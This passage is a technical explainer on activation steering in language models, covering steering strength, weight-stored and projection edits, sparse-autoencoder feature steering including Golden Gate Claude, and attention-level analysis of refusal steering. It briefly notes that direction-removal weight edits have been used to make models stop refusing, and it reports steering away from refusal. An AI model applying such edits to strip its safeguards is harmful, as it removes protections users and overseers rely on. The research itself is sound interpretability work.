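p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

Suppose we steer towards joy, and the next word can be "fine" with M = 0, "happy" with M = 1 or "ecstatic" with M = 2:

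| α | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

As α increases, "happy" first becomes more likely and then less likely. A token gains probability while its M is above the current average, and that average rises with α because probability shifts to tokens with a high M. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that almost all tokens follow this "bump", and that tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens within it. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probability keeps rising, and those with the lowest M, whose probability keeps falling.

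The combined probability of the two joyful words rises from 0.10 through 0.26, 0.57 and 0.87 to almost 1. The theory predicts this S-shaped curve for the target concept as a whole. The probability of any other concept goes to zero if that concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M.

The theory also predicts that for small α, cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rises in proportion to α². Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily makes the model worse overall. This conclusion is almost built into the assumptions, because a model that has learned its data perfectly has the lowest possible cross-entropy on that data, so any change can only raise it. The α² relationship is still informative, because it means that a small amount of steering barely raises cross-entropy.

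For real transformers, they prove only what happens when α becomes very large and the researcher steers every prompt token. The residual stream carries αv to the end of the network, while normalisation limits how much the later layers can add. The scores therefore approach

W · normalise(v)

which doesn't contain h. The model then gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the user has asked.

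Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. The bumps appeared in all the model families. When they steered towards joy at α = 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". When they steered early layers, the dominant tokens were less related to the concept. As predicted, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero steering strength and levelled off at large strengths. This result is stronger evidence than the theorem for the claim that a small amount of steering does little harm, since these models had not learned their data perfectly.

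The evidence for the S-shaped curve was weaker. In their appendix, Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this prediction "partially verified (more often true than false)", with cleaner curves for joy than for lying. They used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether each output expressed the concept. Any related word counted, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a high score doesn't mean the text was usable. In one case, the judge counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, which produced a false early peak. A stricter judging prompt removed most of that peak.

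The theory doesn't give the right α for a new vector, but it can guide the search. Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then choosing the most effective strength below it that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit. Raj set a limit of this kind using accuracy on three general benchmarks. When the allowed loss was 1 percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction (more or less of the behaviour) had no tested strength that was both useful and within the limit. When the allowed loss was 3 points, only one combination had none.

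### Storing the vector in the weights

Suppose the layer before the steering point computes Wz + b, where z is its internal activation and b its bias, and adds the result to the stream. Adding αv afterwards gives

h + (Wz + b) + αv = h + Wz + (b + αv)

So replacing b with b + αv has the same effect as steering at every position. Alex Turner's post *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions* (2024) points out that the method therefore adds no computation when the model runs. Llama 2's layers have no bias terms, so one would have to add a bias first, which is a trivial change. Anyone who received the modified weights would have a permanently steered model, with no need for steering code.

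Adding a steering vector is equivalent to changing a bias only if the same vector is added at every position. A bias can't apply only to the last prompt token or only to the tokens the model generates. Activation Addition can't be written as a bias either, because it adds a different vector at each of several positions. Contrastive Activation Addition is a pure change of bias if it adds the vector at all positions, as Turner's post describes, but not if it steers only generated tokens, as Gao and colleagues classify it.

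The equivalence also fails if the strength depends on the input. Stolfo and colleagues, for example, don't use a fixed α. They take a direction u of length 1 and compute the average position z̄ along u of prompts that contain the instruction. They then move each activation exactly that far along u:

h ← h + (z̄ − u·h)u

An activation that is already at z̄ doesn't move, and one that is far away moves a long way.

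Some input-dependent steering can be built into the weight matrices, but not into a bias. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on image generators, gives an example from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains few parameters by adding the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. In the smallest case, each thin matrix is a single vector, and the change to the weights is baᵀ. For a layer input z, this adds (a·z)b to the output. The direction b is fixed, as in steering, but the strength depends on the input.

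### Removing a direction

Subtracting a fixed vector is a crude way to suppress a behaviour, because some activations contain much more of it than others. Projection removes from each activation exactly the part that lies along u:

h ← h − (u·h)u

In the two-dimensional example, u is (3,1) divided by its length. Projection turns the first token, (1,3), into (−0.8, 2.4), which is at right angles to v. It leaves the second token, (1,−3), unchanged because that token has no component along v. Subtracting 0.6v would have the same effect on the first token, but it would change the second to (−0.8, −3.6), which points away from v.

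*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) puts an adjustable factor λ in front of the projection:

h ← h + λ(u·h)u

Setting λ = −1 gives ordinary removal. Setting λ = −2 reflects the activation, so that a token leaning towards the concept leans equally far away from it. In the example, this turns (1, 3) into (−2.6, 1.8). The paper uses removal to reduce social bias because two prompts may be biased in opposite directions, and adding a constant vector would correct one and make the other worse.

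A positive λ amplifies features that are already present, but *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) points out that it can't create an absent one, because any multiple of zero is zero. Adding a constant vector can create one. The same limit applies to the method in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), which rescales selected coordinates of the activation instead of adding a vector, on the grounds that a constant vector doesn't account for how much activations differ between inputs.

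Projection can be stored in the weights too. If a layer writes Wz to the stream, then removing u from its output is the same as replacing W with

W′ = W − uuᵀW

This removes u from the output of only one layer. Keeping u out of the whole stream requires editing every matrix that writes to it, including the embedding table. Researchers have used such edits to make models stop refusing requests. *WAQS* (2026) argues that these edits are too simple if the concept follows a curve, because they use a single direction for all inputs.

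### Affine maps

All the edits so far, apart from Activation Addition's list of vectors, have the form

h ← Ah + c

where A is a matrix and c a constant vector. This is an affine map. Ordinary steering leaves A as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and sets c = αv. Projection uses A = I − uuᵀ and c = 0. The method of Stolfo and colleagues can be rearranged into the same matrix with c = z̄u.

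The choice of constant matters because it determines how far the activations move. Suppose that activations average 10 along u when a concept is present and 8 when it is absent. Projection sets them all to 0, which removes the concept but also moves every activation far outside its normal range. Setting them all to 9 would remove the concept just as completely while changing the activations much less.

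Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, make this precise. They build on LEACE, an earlier method that removes a concept label Z from activations X by solving

minimise E‖AX + c − X‖², subject to Cov(AX + c, Z) = 0

The first part keeps the average change as small as possible. The second part requires that no coordinate of the edited activation correlate with the concept, so a linear predictor trained with squared error can do no better than a constant guess. In the example with 8 and 10, assuming equally many activations of each kind and an equal spread in all directions, the solution sets everything to 9. It also accounts for activations that vary more in some directions than in others.

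Gaintseva and colleagues prove that plain projection is the best solution if the activations average zero and have the same variance in every direction. Under the same conditions, they prove that reflection is the best solution when the correlation with the concept must change sign. The raw activations of a language model don't generally meet these conditions, so both operations can change them more than necessary, as projection does in the example with 8 and 10.

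Reversing the sign for the whole dataset only makes sense if every example belongs either to the concept or to its opposite. But people who want to turn one concept into another usually want everything else to stay the same. MidSteer doesn't require the two-way split, and it can turn one concept into another without also doing the reverse. Gaintseva and colleagues report that it switches concepts more reliably than ordinary steering, with fewer side effects, in both language models and image generators.

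However, the guarantee covers only linear information in the activations at one point in the network, and later layers are not linear. Even a small average change to the activations may cause a large change in the text.

### Steering only when a condition holds

An affine map still edits every input by the same rule. Conditional steering adds a gate g, which is 0 when the model should run normally and 1 when it should be steered at full strength:

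h ← h + α g(h) v

A simple gate could add the vector only when the activation's component along u exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, we would steer the token (1,3), whose component is 1.9, but not (1,−3). The gate is not an affine function of h, so neither a bias nor a fixed matrix can reproduce it.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* that steering every input degrades the model even on inputs where nothing was wrong. Their method therefore adjusts the strength for each input and layer, and intervenes strongly only when it detects the unwanted behaviour. It can be combined with different kinds of steering. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) applies the idea to individual tokens. Its method limits how many tokens are steered and selects them based on how the text has developed so far as well as the current token.

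A gate avoids unnecessary steering, but the result then depends on a detector. If the detector misses a harmful request, the model is not steered, whereas a constant vector would have had some effect.

### Simple vectors against more expressive edits

The more flexible edits require estimating more numbers. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, a steering vector has 4,096 entries, while an unrestricted matrix A has almost 17 million. Whether the flexibility is worth it should therefore depend on how much data is available.

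Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2024), in *Steering Clear*, tested this in an artificial classification task. They compared steering vectors with more expressive edits, including some that use projections. They made the task harder by packing more features into the same number of dimensions, steering more attributes at once, and giving each attribute more possible values.

Steering vectors performed worse on harder tasks, while the more expressive edits performed worse only when there was too little data. With little data, the simpler steering vectors usually outperformed them, however hard the task was.

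This fits the arithmetic and may help explain why plain addition has remained popular with researchers who have a few hundred examples and want to change one behaviour. However, Krasheninnikov and Krueger didn't test any language models, and their setup leaves out continuous features and superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They don't say how much data would justify switching to a more expressive edit when steering a real model, and a toy task could hardly establish that.

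## Steering with features from sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far all start from something a researcher has already chosen, such as honesty, German or a particular sentence. Researchers can instead train a sparse autoencoder to break a model's activations down into many directions, work out what each direction seems to represent, and only then choose one to steer with. They call these directions "features" and this method "feature steering".

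In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized public model.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation h from the language model and computes one value for each feature i:

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive (zero) or active to some positive degree. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild h from these values:

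ĥ = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Each feature therefore has two vectors. The encoder vector wᵢ determines when the feature is active, and the decoder vector dᵢ is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Training adjusts both, along with the biases, to minimise the average over many activations of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total size of the features' contributions, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the feature values tiny and the decoder vectors long.

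To see what the penalty does, suppose h = (3,4) and the decoder vectors are (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8), each of length 1. The decoder could rebuild h exactly as 3·(1,0) + 4·(0,1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5·(0.6,0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. The second penalty is smaller, so training favours a single direction for a combination that occurs often, without anyone specifying the combinations in advance.

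The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature values. With λ = 1, a value of 4.5 for the third feature gives a lower loss (0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75) than the exact value of 5 (0 + 5 = 5). Templeton and colleagues call this underestimation shrinkage and believe it significantly harms their autoencoders.

This example has three directions but only two dimensions. Real autoencoders have far more directions than dimensions, on the theory that the language model stores its concepts in superposition. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, 65 per cent of the features were never active in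 a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that were. Templeton and colleagues think they are probably still orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Their encoders set every value below a learned threshold to zero, and the training penalty is based on the number of active features instead of the sum of their sizes.

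### Adding a feature and clamping it

The simplest way to steer with a feature is to use its decoder vector as v:

h ← h + αdᵢ

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) use this method in *AXBENCH*, their benchmark of steering methods, where features performed worse than several simpler techniques. Jørgensen and Hansen explain why one steers with the decoder direction dᵢ rather than the encoder weights wᵢ. The encoder only has to detect the feature, so its weights may also reflect things other than the concept, while the decoder has to produce the feature's part of the activation. This is much like the earlier contrast between a probe's direction and the difference of means.

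Templeton and colleagues instead clamp the feature, which means fixing its value at a chosen number s whatever the input. They run the autoencoder on h, replace fᵢ(h) with s, and decode the result. Since the reconstruction is imperfect, they also add back the original error, h − ĥ:

h′ = ĥ + (s − fᵢ(h))dᵢ + (h − ĥ) = h + (s − fᵢ(h))dᵢ

The reconstruction cancels out, and so do all the other features. What remains is ordinary steering along dᵢ with a strength of s − fᵢ(h), which depends on the input. For the feature with d = (0.6,0.8):

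| Feature's value before steering | Amount added with α = 10 | Amount added by clamping to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6, 8) | (6, 8) |
| 4.5 | (6, 8) | (3.3, 4.4) |
| 12 | (6, 8) | (−1.2, −1.6) |

If the feature is inactive, the two operations are identical. If it is already active, clamping adds less, and if its activation is above the chosen value, clamping subtracts. Stolfo and colleagues' method for making a model follow an instruction works the same way, but it measures the activation's position along the steering vector with a dot product instead of an encoder.

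Clamping a feature to s = 0 removes it, much as projection removes a direction, and has no effect on tokens where the feature is inactive. Researchers can also clamp a feature to a negative value, which the encoder could never output. This pushes the activation in the direction opposite to dᵢ.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a third version. This version raises the feature's value by a multiple of the largest value that any feature has on the prompt, then passes the decoder's output to the rest of the model. The formula doesn't add back what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so it changes the activation even at a strength of zero. In the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, the missing part could be up to 35 per cent of the variance.

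### Golden Gate Claude

One of the 34 million features was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. To test this description, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well it matched about 1,000 texts on which the feature was active. The model rated the texts with strong activity as highly consistent with the description. The feature was also active, but more weakly, on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. It was the most active feature, on average, on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

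Templeton and colleagues then clamped the feature to ten times the highest value it had reached on the autoencoder's training data. They clamped it at every token in both the user's message and the reply. Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

The paper came out on 21 May 2024, and later that week Anthropic put a version of the model with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up on its website for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When users asked what it imagined it looked like, it usually described the bridge. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reports that when he asked for names for a pet pelican, the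 model first suggested "Golden Gate".

The announcement doesn't give the clamping value for the public version. If it was ten times the feature's maximum, as in the paper, the demonstration was very close to steering with a constant vector, and Anthropic could have got almost the same model by changing one bias. The feature's own value normally lies between zero and its maximum, so clamping would have added between nine and ten times the maximum at every token.

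Anthropic calls the method a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations and stresses that it used neither fine-tuning nor a hidden instruction to play a bridge. The change is precise in that it follows a single direction, but its effect on behaviour was much less precise, as the bridge came up in most replies whether or not it was relevant.

### Steering as a test of what a feature means

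Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. As with a probe, this doesn't show that the model uses the feature to produce its output, so they test that by steering. If the label is right, turning the feature up should change the output in a way that fits the label.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature that was active on a misspelled variable name in a short Python program. It was also active on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. Templeton and colleagues therefore labelled it "code error". When they clamped it to three times its maximum activation on a correct program, Claude invented an error message. Clamping it to −5 times its maximum on a faulty program made Claude give the output that the program would have produced without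 the fault. When they also added a prompt for a new line of code, Claude rewrote the program correctly, though they describe this last result as sensitive to the details of the prompt.

In another test, they took a feature that was active on functions that add numbers and clamped it to five times its maximum. The program in the prompt multiplied 1 by 2, but Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs. Disturbing the model at random would be unlikely to produce this particular mistake, so it is good evidence that the direction is related to addition.

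One weakness of the test is that it generally requires extreme values. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp features outside their observed range to get interesting results, and used values from −10 to 10 times the observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. The researchers suspect that single features need such extreme values because several related features are normally active together. This is plausible, but it means the experiments show what a direction can do at an unusual strength, not necessarily how much the feature contributes in ordinary use.

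In ordinary use, a feature's activity was a poor guide to its effect on the output. The researchers removed features one at a time on two prompts and measured how the output changed. The correlation between a feature's value and the effect of removing it was only 0.12, compared with about 0.81 for an estimate based on gradients.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares a different kind of score with the effects of very gentle steering along each of the directions with the largest coefficients in that score. The steering changed the probability of an answer by a median of 0.02 to 0.09 per cent. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effects, and they had the wrong sign in 21 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the group (50 per cent is no better than chance). A feature with a high score can apparently have little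 to do with producing the answer.

### What features offer that contrast pairs don't

A difference of means requires a new set of examples for every concept. An autoencoder takes a lot of compute to train, but researchers train it only once and can then look up directions in it. Templeton and colleagues typically needed one or a few well-chosen prompts to find a relevant feature.

More importantly, the autoencoder can contain directions that nobody would have thought to look for. While studying deception, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for internal conflict that they say they might not have predicted. They also mention the Othello model, where researchers first assumed the wrong pair of concepts. Dictionary learning, the general method behind sparse autoencoders, wouldn't have needed that assumption. But an autoencoder might still have missed the right concepts. Templeton and colleagues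 cite a report by Robert Aizi in which autoencoders found only 9 of 180 features of the Othello board.

They also compared the two kinds of steering on seven features. For each, they computed a difference of means from the one or two positive and negative examples that had been enough to find the feature, and tuned its strength by hand. For gender bias and agreement, the difference of means worked about as well as the feature. For secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, only the feature produced useful steering.

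Templeton and colleagues chose these seven cases because feature steering worked in them, so it could win or draw but not lose, and it won five and drew two. The difference of means was also computed from only one or two examples, which is very few for that method. The comparison does suggest, as Templeton and colleagues conclude, that features are useful when examples are scarce. They add that other methods may do as well or better with more data.

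### Anthropic's test on social bias

Most of the results for Claude 3 Sonnet were individual examples. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) reported a larger test with 29 features related to social bias and politics. It measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions covering nine kinds of social bias, and with questions about abortion and immigration. To see whether steering damaged the model, it also measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions.

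Anthropic describes the operation here as adding a constant along the feature, but refers for details to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which describes clamping. These features are presumably inactive on most tokens, so the two operations would usually be the same.

Anthropic tried nine steering factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy stayed fairly close to normal between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the same range held for all 29 features. If the factors are multiples of each feature's maximum activation, as in the earlier paper, then the factor of 10 that made Claude say it was the Golden Gate Bridge was well outside this range.

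In their *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) asked the model to complete a sentence that began with someone asking a nurse a question. Without steering, the model gave several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". With the "gender bias awareness" feature set to 5, it used "she" and added a comment on the history of the profession. At 12, it wrote about women in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

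Within the usable range, steering often changed the intended behaviour:

- Turning up a feature for opposition to abortion made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50 per cent more often.
- A feature for left-wing ideology reduced the same answers by 47 per cent.
- A feature for presenting multiple perspectives lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3 per cent, and the score for age bias by 17 per cent, without a loss of accuracy on BBQ.

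(At least some of these figures seem to be percentage points, because Anthropic also describes a fall from 25 per cent to nearly zero as a decrease of 25 per cent.)

But steering also had unintended effects. Moving "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs increased them by only 3.9 per cent.

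The first of these results also shows that a feature's label can be a poor guide to the direction of its effect. Turning up a feature labelled as awareness of gender bias increased that bias. Anthropic suggests that the model may have overemphasised gender in its answers, and points out that its automated labels describe the topic of the text on which a feature is active, not the effect of turning the feature up.

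The measurements are noisy, since Anthropic sampled only ten answers per question, and the 29 features tested are a tiny part of the dictionary. The side effects may also not be specific to feature steering. Durmus and colleagues gave the unsteered model written instructions about abortion and then asked it about immigration. It chose anti-immigration answers 16 per cent of the time when told to support abortion rights in general, and 51 per cent of the time when told to oppose abortion in general. Opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration may appear together in the model's training text, in which case any method that changes one could change the other.

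Anthropic concludes that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. One reason it gives is that it selected features by the contexts in which they are active, and a feature's effect on the output may not match those contexts.

### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad and colleagues use this mismatch to choose features. They distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which have a clear effect on what the model writes. To measure the difference, they first normalise a feature's decoder vector, multiply it by the unembedding, and list the 20 tokens with the highest scores. These are roughly the tokens that the feature would promote if it acted directly on the output.

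The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature which also appear in this list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly. They take the best-placed token from the list, with rank r and probability p among the |V| tokens of the vocabulary, and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

The output score is P with steering minus P without it. Computing it takes only one run of the model per feature, because when the prompt is neutral, P is close to zero without steering.

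The paper compares two features in Gemma 2. One, in layer 8, was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. At moderate strength, it had no useful effect on how the model continued "She saw a". At high strength, the model kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its list consisted of forms of "hair". With this feature turned up, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

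The first feature's failure makes sense given how later layers use it. Adding its direction in effect marks the current word as "primary", so those layers predict a word likely to follow "primary", without making primary schools the topic of the text.

In samples of 100 features per layer, features with high input scores typically appeared in the first half of the network and features with high output scores in the last third. Features rarely had both. When Arad and colleagues discarded features with output scores below 0.01, about 60 per cent of the sample, the average number of listed tokens in each generated text rose by about 0.4, from 0.5 or 0.6. Discarding random features made no significant difference.

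This experiment is partly circular, because the same list of tokens defines both the output score and success. Arad and colleagues also used Wu and colleagues' benchmark, where a language model judges the text, and report that their selection improved feature steering two- to threefold. That improvement is relative to the scores Wu and colleagues had published for features. Arad and colleagues' own features scored higher than that even without the selection. Compared with these unselected features, the best threshold improved the score by a factor of 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other.

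The method may also miss some good features. Features in the middle layers had low scores of both kinds, yet all the features that Templeton and colleagues steered came from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature for sycophancy or code errors might change the output greatly without promoting any fixed list of words. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues for evaluating feature steering by the pattern of a feature's downstream effects as well as by the text that activates it.

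Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features more carefully and found a closer match between the topics that features detect and the topics they produce when used for steering. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag, counting both missed posts and false alarms. Their full procedure also discards features with very low output scores. They then tested the remaining labels by steering Gemma-2-9B with each feature on 20 unrelated instructions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated whether the labelled topic appeared in the answers.

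Jørgensen and Hansen report that the features were "surprisingly causal" of their labels even when selected only by what they detect, without the output score. So a feature that detects a topic can also steer the output toward it, at least for topics that people use as tags. Since they keep only the 50 best matches, their result doesn't show how often this is true of the other features in the dictionary.

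## What an added vector does inside attention heads

The model processes a steering vector the same way regardless of how researchers obtained it. Once they add αv to the residual stream, every attention head in the next block reads h + αv instead of h, so v could affect both which positions the head attends to and what it copies from them. The algebra below shows how, starting with the simplest case, in which the researcher adds αv at every position and the model has no normalisation.

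### The attention weights

The head now computes the query for position i from hᵢ + αv, and the key for position j from hⱼ + αv. Their dot product has four terms, which the head then divides by √d as usual:

| Term | Varies with the source token j? | Effect on the attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| qᵢ · kⱼ | yes | gives the original weights |
| α qᵢ · (W_K v) | no | none |
| α (W_Q v) · kⱼ | yes | can move attention |
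| α² (W_Q v) · (W_K v) | no | none |

The terms that are equal for all source tokens cancel in the softmax. Only α(W_Q v)·kⱼ remains, which measures how well the query computed from v matches each token's key. The new attention weights are

a′ᵢⱼ ∝ aᵢⱼ exp(α (W_Q v) · kⱼ / √d)

where ∝ means that the head rescales the results to sum to one. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, prove that the weights stay the same if and only if this match is equal for all source tokens.

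The query side matters and the key side doesn't, even though a dot product treats its two vectors alike, because the softmax compares different keys for one query. If every key changes by the same vector, all the scores for that query change by the same amount, so the attention weights stay the same.

### The output

Write W_OV for the product W_O W_V, which determines what the head copies. The output at position i becomes

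W_OV Σⱼ a′ᵢⱼ (hⱼ + αv) = W_OV Σⱼ a′ᵢⱼ hⱼ + αW_OV v

because the attention weights sum to one. The head therefore adds the constant αW_OV v to the stream, whatever the text is about and wherever the head looks. Every visible token carries the same v, so the head copies it from any of them.

For example, suppose a head sees two tokens with h₁ = (1,0) and h₂ = (0,1), gives them attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and has a W_OV that swaps the two coordinates. Without steering, its output is

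0.7·(0,1) + 0.3·(1,0) = (0.3, 0.7)

Now add αv = (2,0) to both tokens. If the attention weights don't move, the output is

0.7·(0,3) + 0.3·(1,2) = (0.3, 2.7)

The difference is (0,2), which is αv with its coordinates swapped. Each head in the layer transforms the steering vector with its own W_OV.

If steering also raises the second token's score by 1 more than the first token's, the weights become about 0.46 and 0.54, and the output is (0.54, 2.46). The output still includes the constant (0, 2), but the head now mixes the original content in different proportions.

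*DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of adding separate vectors to a head's queries, keys and values. A vector added to every key has no effect. A vector added to every value passes unchanged to the head's output, and a vector added to the queries only changes the attention weights. Ordinary steering through the residual stream adds a vector to all three at once, in proportions that W_Q, W_K and W_V determine.

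### Where the exact result fails

Normalisation is the most important complication. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models divide each token's vector by the root mean square of its entries before it enters an attention head. Adding αv changes that divisor by a different amount for each token, so the key-side term varies between source tokens and no longer cancels.

Steering also changes the head's output. With this normalisation, and with the attention weights held at 0.7 and 0.3, the output in the example goes from (0.42, 0.99) to (0.19, 1.37). The steering vector contributes (0, 1.04) instead of (0, 2), and the original content shrinks to less than half its size. If the weights were 0.3 and 0.7, the steering vector would contribute (0, 1.17). *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) derives the general result that each head's contribution from v has a fixed direction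 and a length that depends on the input.

Adding the vector after normalisation, to the copy that the attention layer reads, avoids this problem. Torop and colleagues call this communication steering and consider it a strong but underused method. The MLP in the same block does not receive the vector, because it reads from the stream separately.

Rotary position encoding, which Llama, Gemma and Qwen also use, causes a different problem. The head rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the score reflects the distance between two tokens. The contribution of v to the key therefore varies with position, and steering can move attention towards nearer or more distant tokens regardless of what they contain. The rotation doesn't apply to values, so the result for the output still holds. Torop and colleagues leave rotary encoding out of their proof for brevity and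 state that the argument extends to it with minor modifications. This extension is easy to see for a vector added to the keys after the rotation, but a vector added to the residual stream enters before the rotation. GPT-2 doesn't have this problem because it adds position information to the embedding at the start.

The result also depends on steering every position. If a researcher steers only the token at position m, then for any later token i only the score for m changes, so the key-side term affects the attention weights. The head also adds αaᵢₘW_OV v, which is proportional to the attention aᵢₘ that m receives. In the example without normalisation, again with fixed weights, steering only the first token gives (0.3, 2.1), and steering only the second gives (0.3, 1.3). This may partly explain why Gao and colleagues could steer a single prompt token so much more strongly than the whole prompt.

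The algebra applies only to the first block after the steering point. From the next block on, the input to the heads includes both v and the changes v caused in the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, which differ from token to token.

### Freezing attention while steering refusal

The algebra shows which routes a steering vector can take, but not which ones a trained model uses. Cheng and colleagues tested this for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They steered each model with a difference of means, computed from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at one layer near the middle and at every token of the prompt and the reply.

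They first looked for the parts of the model that pass on the steering vector's effect. They treated the model as a network of connections, each running from one component's output to another's input, with separate inputs for a head's queries, keys and values. For each connection, they estimated how far the choice of next token would shift towards the steered model's choice if only that connection carried its steered value. Qwen has 195,865 connections from the steering layer onwards, too many to test one by one, so they approximated each shift using gradients at ten steps between no steering and full steering.

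They then kept the most important connections and reset all the others to their unsteered values. About 10 per cent of the connections in Gemma, 11 per cent in Llama and 8 per cent in Qwen were enough to preserve 85 per cent of steering's effect on the scores of the competing tokens. The connections outside these sets preserved almost none of it.

Cheng and colleagues also counted where the strongest of these connections lead, using the top 100 in Gemma, 1,000 in Llama and 1,500 in Qwen:

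| Destination | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 0% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Values | 16.0% | 31.9% | 24.0% |
| MLP layers | 50.0% | 52.8% | 56.0% |
| Unembedding | 34.0% | 7.8% | 14.2% |

Queries and keys receive between 69 and 81 per cent of all the connections in these models, so their share of the strongest ones is strikingly low. But in Llama and Qwen, they still receive about 44 per cent of all the connections needed to reach the 85 per cent mark.

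In a more direct test, Cheng and colleagues froze the attention weights. For each new token, they ran the unsteered model on the text so far and saved its attention weights at every layer. They then generated the token by running the steered model on the same text with the saved weights in place of its own. The vector could still change what information the heads copied, but not how much weight they gave each token. This procedure applies to a steered model the thought experiment that Elhage and colleagues proposed for analysing heads.

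Steering still worked. On harmless requests, which the unsteered models almost never refused, steering made Gemma refuse 100 per cent of the time, Llama 97 per cent and Qwen 98 per cent. With frozen attention weights, the rates were 97, 86 and 93 per cent. Across all three models, and across steering both towards refusal and away from it, freezing reduced the success rate by an average of 8.83 percentage points. Other interventions did far more damage:

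| What Cheng and colleagues removed | Average loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Steering's effect on the attention weights | 8.83 |
| Steering's entire effect on the values | 64.00 |
| The direct contribution of v to the values | 47.00 |
| The direct contribution of v to the MLP inputs | 45.17 |

The direct contribution to the values is the term αW_OV v from the derivation, adjusted for normalisation. Removing this term caused nearly three quarters of the loss caused by removing every change to the values. So a large part of refusal steering consists of heads copying a transformed version of the vector, much as in the two-token example.

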